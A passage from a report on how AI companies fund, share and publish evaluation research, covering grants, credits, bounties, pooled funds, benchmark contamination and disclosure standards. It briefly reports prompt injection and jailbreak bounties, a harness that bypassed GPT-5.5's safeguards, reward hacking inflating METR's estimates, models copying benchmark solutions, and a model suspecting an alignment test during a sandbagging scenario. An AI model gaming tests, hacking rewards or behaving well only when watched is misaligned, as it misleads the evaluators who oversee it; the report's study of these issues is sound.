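Foundation grants give an idea of what a new test costs. Open Philanthropy recommended $517,693 over two years for a benchmark of how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) do data science. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a research organisation, for tests of whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Smaller grants can pay for useful work that requires no new test. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which has written a common data format for evaluation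 results, for a public dashboard for comparing them.

How a team divides its budget between people and computing depends on the test. Consider again the 200 hacking challenges from the beginning of this report. If a model makes ten attempts at each and uses 10 million tokens per attempt, it uses 20 billion tokens. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the run costs $20,000. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the higher limit that the AI Security Institute tried, it costs $200,000. Testing five models would then cost $1 million, almost twice the Open Philanthropy grant. (Real prices differ widely between models, and many attempts would end before they reached the limit.)

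By contrast, a test of how chatbots treat distressed users may spend far more on expert reviewers than on computing. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 100 items if each is a long conversation and at least 1,000 if each is a single exchange. It also recommends averaging several runs and checking automatic graders against human experts. Suppose a team writes 100 conversations of 50,000 tokens and runs each of them five times on ten models. That comes to 250 million tokens, or $250 at the same assumed price. If three clinicians then rate one run of every conversation on every model, and each rating takes 15 minutes, they will work for 750 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs $112,500.

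Credits would save the hacking team most of its costs and the wellbeing team almost nothing.

### Credits and computing

A company can give researchers credits, which let them use its models or computers for free up to a limit. Usually the researchers propose a project, the company approves it, and the researchers own the results. Credits are counted at the retail price, but they cost the company less than that because it pays only to run the model, which may cost little if it has spare capacity.

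Research papers often acknowledge this kind of support. *YourBench* (2025), which presents a method for building custom test sets, lists six sources of free or subsidised computing. Microsoft provided models and credits on its Azure cloud service, and Anthropic gave credits through its External Researcher Access Program. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, helped with the cost of running models, and two smaller companies ran models for the team. The researchers also used a publicly funded supercomputer. No single supplier could have stopped the whole project by withdrawing, although the team would have lost some of its models.

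*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) received a similar mix of support. OpenAI gave the researchers access to several models, DeepSeek and Meta allowed the use of their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Microsoft supported the work through the same grant programme that helped *YourBench*. Spanish and European public bodies provided research funding. Microsoft's programme helps academics use Azure, and its listed goals also include measuring progress through "new evaluation methods".

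Credits don't cover a doctoral student's living expenses, which is a drawback when a project has no other support. Credits also make the donor's models the cheapest to study. A team with $50,000 of credits from one company and nothing from the others will probably develop its test on that company's models, then run a smaller version on the rest. This could hurt the donor as easily as help it, because researchers find more faults in the models they study most.

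OpenAI counts credits as compensation, though people sometimes treat them as too minor to matter when judging an evaluator's independence. For the hacking test, credits would be worth more than many cash grants. METR's free use of AI products is also compensation by OpenAI's definition. Transluce's policy is more consistent, as it allows compute credits but requires the organisation to disclose them.

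### Early access to models

Some researchers need a model that the company hasn't released, which they can't get with credit. Open Philanthropy says that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access and that tighter security will make the problem worse. A company can therefore support a study by giving the researchers early access to a model, even if it pays them nothing.

OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for such access in December 2024, and applications closed on 10 January 2025. *Early access for safety testing* suggested that researchers build new evaluations of abilities that might threaten safety or security, or make controlled demonstrations of serious harm that might come from a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. One of OpenAI's examples was AgentHarm, a benchmark of how readily AI agents carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI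 chose the participants but left them considerable freedom over what to build.

Early access suits tests of abilities that current models lack. If every available model fails every task, researchers can't tell whether the test measures the ability or is broken, and a stronger model may help them find out. Most other research on testing methods needs only a public model.

### Fellowships

A fellowship funds a person rather than a project. The company, or a programme it funds, selects the fellows and often gives them a supervisor, who may strongly influence what they study. Fellowships suit people who are new to the subject and projects that are too small or uncertain for a large grant.

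Anthropic runs a fellowship in AI safety research, a field broader than evaluation. The funding directory Granted puts the computing budget at roughly $60,000 per fellow for four months. Fellows in Britain also receive £2,310 a week, or about £39,000 over 17 weeks. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for a grant in 2026, the computing is worth about £45,000, more than the fellow's pay. According to the directory, most academic grants in AI safety include very little computing.

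Fellowships can support work that is critical of the field. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks with a technique from psychology, based on the idea that scores should agree when tests measure the same quality and diverge when they don't. Two of the paper's researchers held a Microsoft fellowship, and another did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. The paper identifies limitations in safety benchmarks, and the researchers worried that opponents of safety testing might cite the findings to argue against it. This one example shows only that company fellows can publish unwelcome findings about the industry's tests, since the paper was not about Microsoft.

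A fellow differs little from an employee, especially if the company uses the fellowship to decide whether to hire them. A fellow who hopes to join the company has more reason to please it than a professor who receives the same amount but has a permanent post elsewhere.

### Bounties

In a bounty programme, a company decides which faults count and offers a reward for each one reported. Anyone who meets the conditions can take part, but the company pays only those who find such a fault.

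OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It accepts reports of AI agents doing harmful things, models revealing proprietary information, and people getting around account restrictions. One category is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI agent obeys them. The attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it excludes less reliable attacks that could still do a lot of damage. For example, an attack that works on one agent in ten would succeed about ten times if a criminal tried it on a hundred people's agents.

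The public programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI handles some of them in private campaigns, for example on biological risks in GPT-5. Its announcement gives no reward amounts.

A bounty reverses the usual conflict of interest, because participants earn money for reporting a model's failures. It is also good for finding failures that the company's staff didn't anticipate. But it can't measure how common those failures are, because nobody gets paid for reporting attempts that find nothing. Ten valid reports might come from 100 attempts or from 100,000. To compare models, researchers have to turn the reported failures into a set of test cases and run every model on all of them.

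### Contributions to shared funds

Several contributors can pay into a pooled fund, and a body that none of them controls alone distributes the money. A contributing company gives up the choice of individual projects. In return, it shares the cost of tests that its competitors would use anyway, which partly addresses the public-good problem.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the AI Safety Fund, together with several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the fund began in October 2023 and totals more than $10 million. The first round of grants began in April 2024, when the Meridian Institute ran the fund. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* emphasised that Meridian ran it independently. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, which the four companies founded, has managed the fund itself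 since then.

The change of manager made the fund less independent of the industry, because there is no longer an outside administrator between the four member companies and the applicants, and all four might prefer to avoid the same subject. It did not make the fund less independent of any one company. OpenAI, for example, can't easily stop a project that the other members support.

In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of a little over $5 million, an average of more than $450,000. The Forum had received over 100 proposals. Several of the projects were clearly evaluation research:

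- SecureBio received a grant to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.
- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer.
- Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.
- Faculty, now Anthropic's embedded evaluator, received money for automated testing of biosecurity risks.

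The fund requested these proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners about a year later, although some may have received their money earlier. That is a long wait when a test can become too easy for new models in eighteen months.

The fund has supported tests that developers use. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to see whether models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses, and a set of benchmarks on bacterial threats. OpenAI, which had helped pay for the virology test, later included it among the outside evaluations that supplement its own. Its competitors got to use the test too. The fund intends to spend its remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles.

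Companies can also contribute to a fund that a government body runs. *The Alignment Project*, run by the UK AI Security Institute, supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and, for some projects, computing and API credits. Its funders include governments, foundations and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of vetted projects the fund can afford.

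That claim is believable, since the institute had already collected and reviewed the proposals when OpenAI joined. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, and an expert advisory board leads the programme. At the time, the government planned a second round for the summer. The institute has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so researchers counting on a second round would need another funder.

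Counting the whole £27 million as support for evaluation research would be misleading, because most of it is for alignment, and only some alignment research improves tests. According to UK AISI, for example, one funded project examines whether a different training technique makes a model's development more predictable.

Shared funds can also pay people to check what AI systems produce. *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported a $15 million programme backed by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a philanthropy that supports mathematics and science. The programme will fund mathematicians to evaluate AI-generated research. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI had published hundreds of manuscripts by one of its models, and it has withdrawn three of them. Judging a new proof, like writing a hard test question, takes scarce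 expertise, and the companies whose models produce the proofs have good reason to help pay for it.

### Investment in evaluation firms

A company can also buy shares in a firm that makes tests. The firm keeps ownership of its tests and decides how to spend the money, but a large investor may get a seat on the board or a veto over major decisions. Investment suits software that needs years of maintenance, such as a platform that other people use to build and run evaluations. A two-year grant would pay for the first version of such a platform but not for maintaining it afterwards.

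Buying shares in an evaluation firm creates the most lasting conflict of interest, because the firm can't get rid of a shareholder as easily as a contractor can change clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that AI developers should not own or govern the organisations that embed evaluators with them. Applying that rule to all research on evaluation methods would be too strict, because outsiders can check for themselves whether a benchmark works if the firm publishes its code, tasks and data. Ownership matters more when the tests are secret, since customers have to trust the firm, and a developer that controlled it could see the questions before its competitors did.

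The table compares the nine arrangements. Individual contracts can differ, especially on ownership.

| Arrangement | What the company provides | Who selects the work | Who usually owns the result | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grant call | Cash, often with credits | Company staff or a panel they appoint, from researchers' proposals | The researchers | New ways to measure poorly understood behaviour |
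| Commissioned work | Payment for a specified product | The company | The company, sometimes with rights for the researchers | Large sets of questions; reviews of the company's own methods |
| Direct fees | Payment for time | The company picks the evaluator, who may choose the method | Whoever the contract names | Assessments of a particular model |
| Credits and computing | Free or cheaper use of models and computers | The researchers, with the company's approval | The researchers | Long agent tasks; comparisons of many models |
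| Early access | Use of an unreleased model | The researchers, if the company admits them | The researchers, within the access terms | Tests of abilities that public models lack |
| Fellowship | A stipend, often with computing and supervision | The company picks the person; fellow and supervisor settle the project | Depends on the programme | Newcomers; small or uncertain projects |
| Bounty | A reward for each accepted fault | The company sets the scope; participants choose what to try | Depends on the programme's rules | Finding unexpected failures |
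| Shared fund | A contribution to a common budget | The fund's managers and reviewers | The researchers, within the fund's terms | Tests that many developers need |
| Investment | Capital in return for shares | The firm's managers, under some influence from investors | The firm | Software that needs long-term maintenance |

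## Should AI companies publish their own evaluation methods?

Companies that sponsor research on testing also have their own tests, and outsiders can't improve a test without knowing how it works. Suppose a company pays a university team to write a better test of hacking ability but keeps its existing test secret. The team may spend months rebuilding what the company already has, or repeat a mistake the company's staff already corrected. Publishing the test would prevent this waste and help many people the company doesn't pay. However, published questions can end up in training data, and a few would be useful to criminals. Most of the risk comes from the questions and answers, so a description of how the company ran and scored the test is usually much safer to publish. Readers also need that description to understand the score.

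### What outsiders can do with a published method

The most basic use of a published method is to run the test again. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results in one database. They found 181 measurements reported by more than one organisation, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the 5% the researchers allowed. To decide which score to believe, a reader has to know how each organisation ran the test. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

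When a company publishes its evaluation methods, outsiders can look for errors. The people who wrote a test know what each question is supposed to mean, which makes it hard for them to notice that it could mean something else. Outsiders can also run the test on other companies' models. If a developer reports that its model solved half of a secret set of hacking challenges, a customer or regulator can't tell whether a competitor's model would have solved a quarter or all of them.

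The last use, building on the method, matters most for sponsorship. A grantee who can see a company's test can replace questions that have become too easy, translate it, or check its automatic grader against human experts. A team with a $500,000 grant can do more if it doesn't have to start from nothing. Anthropic already accepts this reasoning for others, since it requires the researchers in its wellbeing programme to publish their tests. The same reasoning applies to a company's own tests unless publishing them would do a specific harm.

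### Why a score needs its method

METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could handle fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR excluded successes that came from reward hacking. Someone who saw only the lower number couldn't have judged whether METR was right to exclude them, while the higher number alone would have suggested that the model could handle tasks twice as long. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the estimate depends on that decision.

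Results also depend on the token budget. The AI Security Institute's scores on simulated networks rose by up to 59% with a larger budget and had not levelled off at the largest one, and OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker. If an attempt costs $50 and works 2% of the time, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average, so each success costs about $2,500. That is cheap for a criminal who expects to steal a million dollars.

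Even a careful score can support the wrong claim. OpenAI distinguishes three claims that evaluators might want to make, and each needs a different set-up:

- **The model can do something.** The evaluator should use the best harness and budget that a capable user might have. GPT-5.5, for instance, did better on OpenAI's own simulated networks when the harness condensed the record of earlier steps so that the model kept the relevant parts.
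- **One model is better than another.** The evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. METR does this for its time estimates, and when it added tasks and moved to different software, it announced the change and tested models again.
- **The safeguards hold.** The evaluator should try the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount with a stated budget.

A score from a plain, standard test harness may be good enough for ranking two models but still badly underestimate what either could do for a determined user. Unless the company publishes its method, readers can't tell whether the score supports only the ranking or also a claim about the limits of what the models can do.

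In its playbook for third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks that reports state the claim, the content of the tasks, the exact system under test, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as contamination. It allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. A company that tests its own model makes the same choices and has more reason to prefer those that make the model look good, so its reports should meet at least the same standard.

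### What reviewers changed in the gpt-oss tests

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible and invited outsiders to criticise the experiment. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, published its own account. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on an earlier model, then met them to answer questions. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

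Several of the urgent ones concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten the expert benchmark score on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so METR thought it especially important in deciding whether a model counted as highly dangerous. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also added training data for this skill, which it made by having o3 insert errors into real procedures, and published figures that separated refusals from genuine failures.

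In the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI lists the changes it made and describes a new test, TroubleshootingBench, that it added partly in response. Scientists recorded 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and wrote three questions about each. OpenAI then gave the questions to 12 experts with doctorates. No model reached the experts' 80th-percentile score of 36.4%.

OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference may be the recommendation that OpenAI publish clear criteria for "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework treats a model as significantly increasing the risk of severe harm. METR considered this recommendation only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it weighs many kinds of evidence together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for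 biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them. The reviewers could therefore check how OpenAI had measured the danger, but not what score would have counted as "High".

The model card also gives reasons for rejecting only three recommendations, although METR alone made at least eight that OpenAI did not adopt. Some entries may combine several suggestions, and METR says it received reasons for the rest, but those reasons aren't public, so readers can't assess them. In one of the three published cases, a reviewer had suggested leaving ProtocolQA out of the danger thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI answered that removing it would leave a major gap, a claim that outside biologists can evaluate.

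The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise, and had to approve METR's account. Even so, a few weeks of partial disclosure improved the data, the tests and the reporting. A single case in which the company wanted advice can't establish how often outside criticism would help, but it shows that a well-funded testing team can miss things that outsiders notice.

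### Errors and contamination in SWE-bench

Public tests allow more people to look for mistakes. They also allow models to learn the answers, and two coding benchmarks show both effects.

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and hidden automatic tests decide whether its fix works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from an older one. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

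In one task, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair under another name failed. Another task's description covered one fault, but its tests checked the repair of three. The original reviewers had missed such problems even though they were looking for them.

The audit was biased because it covered only problems that a model often failed. It was good at finding tests that were too strict and poor at finding tests that were too easy to satisfy. Developers have more reason to look for errors that lower their scores. A public benchmark lets someone with the opposite interest check the other 362 problems.

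OpenAI also looked for contamination after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling a detail from the software's release notes. It had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with up to 15 turns per problem, to try to extract what they had memorized. All of them could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

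OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within the year, after auditing the benchmark. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair would pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark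 because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI proposes to address contamination by writing more tests in private. It cites GDPval, for which experts in various professions write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. Keeping the tasks private is reasonable, but the SWE-bench audits show that many faults can survive a careful internal review, and nobody outside the company can look for faults in a secret test. OpenAI adds that such audits take much less work now that AI agents can help. That makes publication more useful than it was when every check took an engineer an afternoon.

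Secrecy would not have protected SWE-bench very well from contamination. SWE-bench took its bugs and fixes from public software projects, so the answers were online before the benchmark existed. A company that wants an uncontaminated test has to write new questions, whether or not it later publishes them.

### Dangerous details

Publishing some tests could hurt people, as well as ruin the tests through contamination. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can fix a failed virus experiment needs a question about the experiment and the correct answer, and a would-be bioterrorist needs that same answer.

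OpenAI deals with this by describing the test but withholding the questions. It built one set of biology questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and has never published them. The model card for gpt-oss explains that they are multiple-choice questions about the five stages of making a biological threat, and that no model exceeded the experts' consensus score of 80%. This gives readers a rough idea of how dangerous the model is without teaching them how to make a biological threat.

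Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in their paper on the gpt-oss experiment, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acknowledge that their account could teach criminals how to retrain a model for harm, but they judged that openness was worth the risk because they gave only general details and did not release the retrained model. They also state their assumptions about the attacker, who has technical expertise and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. These assumptions matter more to most readers than the exact training settings, because someone who worries about a foreign government will want to know that the experiment assumed an attacker with fewer resources.

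Tests of safeguards pose a similar problem. When testing GPT-5.5, experts at the AI Security Institute built a harness that inserted a method of bypassing the safeguards into every exchange with the model. In its playbook, OpenAI explains what the harness did but leaves out the wording of the attack. Publishing the wording while it still worked would have let anyone copy the attack. Once OpenAI had fixed the weakness, other developers could have used the wording to check their own models.

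These are good reasons to withhold questions, answers, attack prompts and the weights of a dangerous model, but not the number of attempts, the token budget, the choice of human experts or the score that counts as dangerous. For example, knowing OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability probably wouldn't help a terrorist.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well in a published test because its training data described the test. This would be more serious than ordinary contamination, such as memorising a mathematics problem, which gives the model one undeserved correct answer. A model that recognises a test of honesty might be honest only during that test.

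Keeping a test secret gives limited protection, because a model can suspect a test from the scenario itself, without remembering a published one. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in its reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In comparison runs without the threat, the figure was 0%.

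Publishing the scenarios can still do harm if developers train on them, even by accident. The best response is probably to publish the method for making scenarios and write new ones for each important test. Publishing the results also helps, because Apollo's finding about suspicion gives readers a reason not to trust the model's good behaviour too much. A report that gave only the correct answers would have looked better but left out that finding.

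### Trade secrets

Companies often say that disclosure would help their competitors. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, and its reports quote the companies' explanations. According to the center's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic declined to answer many questions about its training data "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Anthropic met three of the first 18 indicators, which cover data. The center's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI credit for one of the first 29, which cover data, computing and energy. OpenAI mostly answered "not disclosed" without giving a reason.

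These results are about how companies build their models, not how they test them, and trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold details about building than about testing. A competitor might build a better rival to Claude if it learned exactly what data went into it, but would gain very little from learning that Anthropic allowed ten attempts per question, with a limit of a million tokens.

Elicitation is an exception, because drawing out a model's best performance can require the same techniques as training it. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods to make gpt-oss dangerous, so a full account of the test would have revealed some of how OpenAI develops its products. A company may also sell a harness that gets unusually good work out of a model. It can reasonably keep such details private if it says what kind of technique it used and how much the technique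 changed the results.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is withholding information to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. When Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers for their study of social impacts, an employee of one company said that firms leave out environmental results because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. The interviews were few and anonymous, but they are a reason to ask a company for a specific explanation of each omission. An outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement could check a claim like "publishing this prompt would reveal how we train our models" more easily than "this information is proprietary".

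### How much companies disclose now

Developers disclose little about their methods, although the studies that measure this have weaknesses of their own.

In their study of social impacts, Reuel and colleagues scored reports from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64. Among the 186 reports released with new models, those from industry averaged 0.56 and those from academic developers averaged 0.77. Some companies also became less open over time. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its latest.

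The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates how much more thorough outside studies are. A report on a new model has to cover everything from coding to privacy and gets a zero for each subject it skips. The researchers assembled the outside studies from public rankings and a search for those same subjects. They kept only peer-reviewed papers from the search, so nearly all the studies were bound to discuss their subject in some detail. The comparison shows that readers who want to know about bias should look at outside research, but it doesn't show that a typical outsider would report a hacking test more than three times as thoroughly as OpenAI does.

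*Evaluation Cards* allows a fairer comparison, since it includes 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each report gave the basic settings that someone would need to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. On average, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%. Across the whole database, 96.5% of results lacked at least one. No result from a test of AI agents recorded the limits on the agent's work, although OpenAI's playbook shows how strongly such limits affect the score. Some blanks may only mean that nobody copied the setting into the database, but this wouldn't explain why developers did worse than outsiders on the same tests. (One of the paper's senior researchers lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among several sources of support, which evidently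 did not prevent an unflattering result.)

Outside evaluators disclose more about their methods than about how they were chosen and paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on advanced models from developers and outside evaluators and scored them from 0 to 2 on several features. The reports did fairly well at explaining what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15), poorly on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35), and worst on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three reports, all from developers, received any credit for this last feature, and every report from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute scored zero on it. The scores measure what the reports contained, not whether the evaluators had conflicts of interest, and METR and others have since published more about their funding. But someone who read only an evaluator's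 report could not have answered most of the five questions about independence at the beginning of this report.

### Reporting standards and shared tools

Several groups have tried to develop standard forms that address such complaints. Audit Cards cover who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators also use the cards to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues accept that evaluators may have to redact sensitive passages. A visible redaction is better than an unmarked omission because readers know that something is missing.

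STREAM is a reporting standard that began with tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers who follow it explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model compared with people, and how they interpreted the result. The last item, which is easy to neglect, would have covered METR's complaint about gpt-oss, since a biology score means little until the developer explains what score would have changed its decision.

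For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues collect information from existing sources and show readers what is missing, rather than asking people to fill in another form. They point out that earlier forms have not been widely used, partly because they duplicate work. In their comparison of these schemes, STREAM covers part of what a report should contain but has no format for data from individual runs. Developers could use both, following STREAM to decide what to explain and storing the settings in the database.

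None of these schemes forces a company to disclose anything. A company that sponsors research could use one for its own tests and require its grantees to use it too, so that both report the same details with their results.

Companies can also release software, as Anthropic did in October 2025 with Petri, an open-source tool for finding bad behaviour in models. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an AI model acts it out with the model under test, playing the users and the tools over many turns. Another model then scores the conversations. A tool like this is safer to publish than a fixed set of questions, because researchers can keep writing new situations. But if everyone used it, they would all tend to miss the same problems, especially since AI models do both the acting and the grading. Researchers would still need to check samples by hand and build some tests in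 other ways.

OpenAI suggests using Codex CLI, its open-source coding tool, as a common harness for comparing coding agents, and asks outside evaluators to include at least one run with Codex when they test OpenAI's models. This would make results easier to repeat, but it could favour OpenAI if its models work better in Codex than competitors' models do. Researchers can inspect the code and test for this bias by running the same tasks in another harness. OpenAI's advice allows this, since it also accepts a fixed set of several standard harnesses.

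### Between full publication and secrecy

A company that can't publish everything has at least four other options.

| Option | What outsiders gain | What remains hidden | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the method but not the questions | They can interpret the score and build a similar test | Errors in individual questions | Dangerous subjects, such as virology |
| Publish most questions and hold some back | They can inspect and repeat most of the test, and look for contamination | Errors in the held-out questions | Mathematics, coding and other general abilities |
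| Publish everything later | They can eventually inspect the whole test | Everything, while the result still affects decisions | Tests that have become too easy; attacks that no longer work |
| Show everything to vetted researchers | Specialists can examine the details | Whatever the reviewers may not repeat | Costly experiments and hazardous material |

A held-out set can reveal contamination by simple arithmetic. Return to the team with 200 hacking challenges. It chooses 150 at random to publish and keeps 50. A year later, a new model solves 80% of the published challenges and 56% of the others. Since the team divided the challenges at random, the two groups should be about equally difficult, and the gap of 24 percentage points suggests that the model has seen the published ones. The margin of error is

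$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{150} + \frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{50}} \approx 0.15,$$

so the true gap is probably between 9 and 39 points. If the model had solved 70% of the held-out challenges, the gap of 10 points would have been too small to prove anything. Small held-out sets therefore detect only severe contamination. They also need a keeper other than the developer, a role that Epoch AI took on for part of FrontierMath.

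Publishing the remaining questions online still requires some care. OpenAI advises protecting the files with a password and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for in their training data to find and remove the file. This depends on the developers' cooperation, so it would prevent accidental training on the questions but wouldn't stop a company that wanted to cheat.

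Publishing evaluation methods after a delay does a company little harm, since a test that every new model passes no longer needs protection. One of OpenAI's published sample agreements ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. Some benchmarks stop being useful sooner than that. Researchers could still check whether the company's old conclusions were sound, and grantees could learn from the mistakes. Delay doesn't solve the problem for biology tests, because a recipe that is dangerous today will probably still be dangerous in 2028.

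Sharing with vetted researchers is the only one of the four options that gives outsiders the full details while a decision is still open. OpenAI chose it for gpt-oss. The public then has to rely on the reviewers, whom the company usually selects, and on what the company lets them see. To reduce this dependence, METR suggested that a company ideally publish its danger thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. If new tests make that impractical, the company could give the updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before it runs the tests. The reviewers could then confirm that the company had not moved the threshold after seeing the score, even if nobody else saw the test questions.

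## Does the source of money change what research finds?

Outside reviewers can check how a company ran a test, but a sponsor can affect results earlier, by choosing what to study and who studies it. A funding effect is a systematic difference in results or conclusions between sponsored and unsponsored research. Medical researchers have looked for one since the mid-1990s, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts hundreds of such studies. Economists have also run an experiment on pollution auditors in India. Both kinds of evidence suggest that funding matters, but they are weaker evidence about AI than people sometimes assume.

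### How honest results can mislead

Suppose twenty honest, competent research groups estimate how often the same model gives a harmful answer to a dangerous request. Their estimates range from 1% to 20% because they chose different requests, graders and numbers of attempts. The number of attempts alone could explain most of the range, since a model with a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on a single attempt has about an 18% chance of giving at least one in twenty attempts.

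Now a company offers to pay for more of this work. It picks the five groups with the lowest estimates, perhaps because their methods resemble those of its own staff. If these groups repeat their studies and get the same results, the average is 3%. Alternatively, the company funds all twenty groups but publishes only results of 10% or less. The ten published studies then average 5.5%. In both cases, nobody has falsified anything, and a reader checking any one study would find nothing wrong with it.

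Selective publication is easier to discover than a selective choice of researchers. If twenty groups register their plans in advance and only ten publish papers, a reader can ask about the other ten. If the company funds only five of the twenty groups, no papers are missing, because the other fifteen never started. To detect this choice, a reader would have to know who else applied, or notice that the funded groups' methods tend to give low numbers.

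The choice of question comes earlier still. The company might fund all twenty groups to test requests in English and nobody to test requests in Swahili, where the model's safeguards may be weaker. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a possible case of this in nutrition. Fabbri and colleagues examined research projects sponsored by the food industry and found that 40% concerned lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, while 10% concerned highly processed food. Every one of those projects may have been sound. (The two percentages don't prove that the sponsors caused the imbalance, since that would require similar figures for projects with other funding.)

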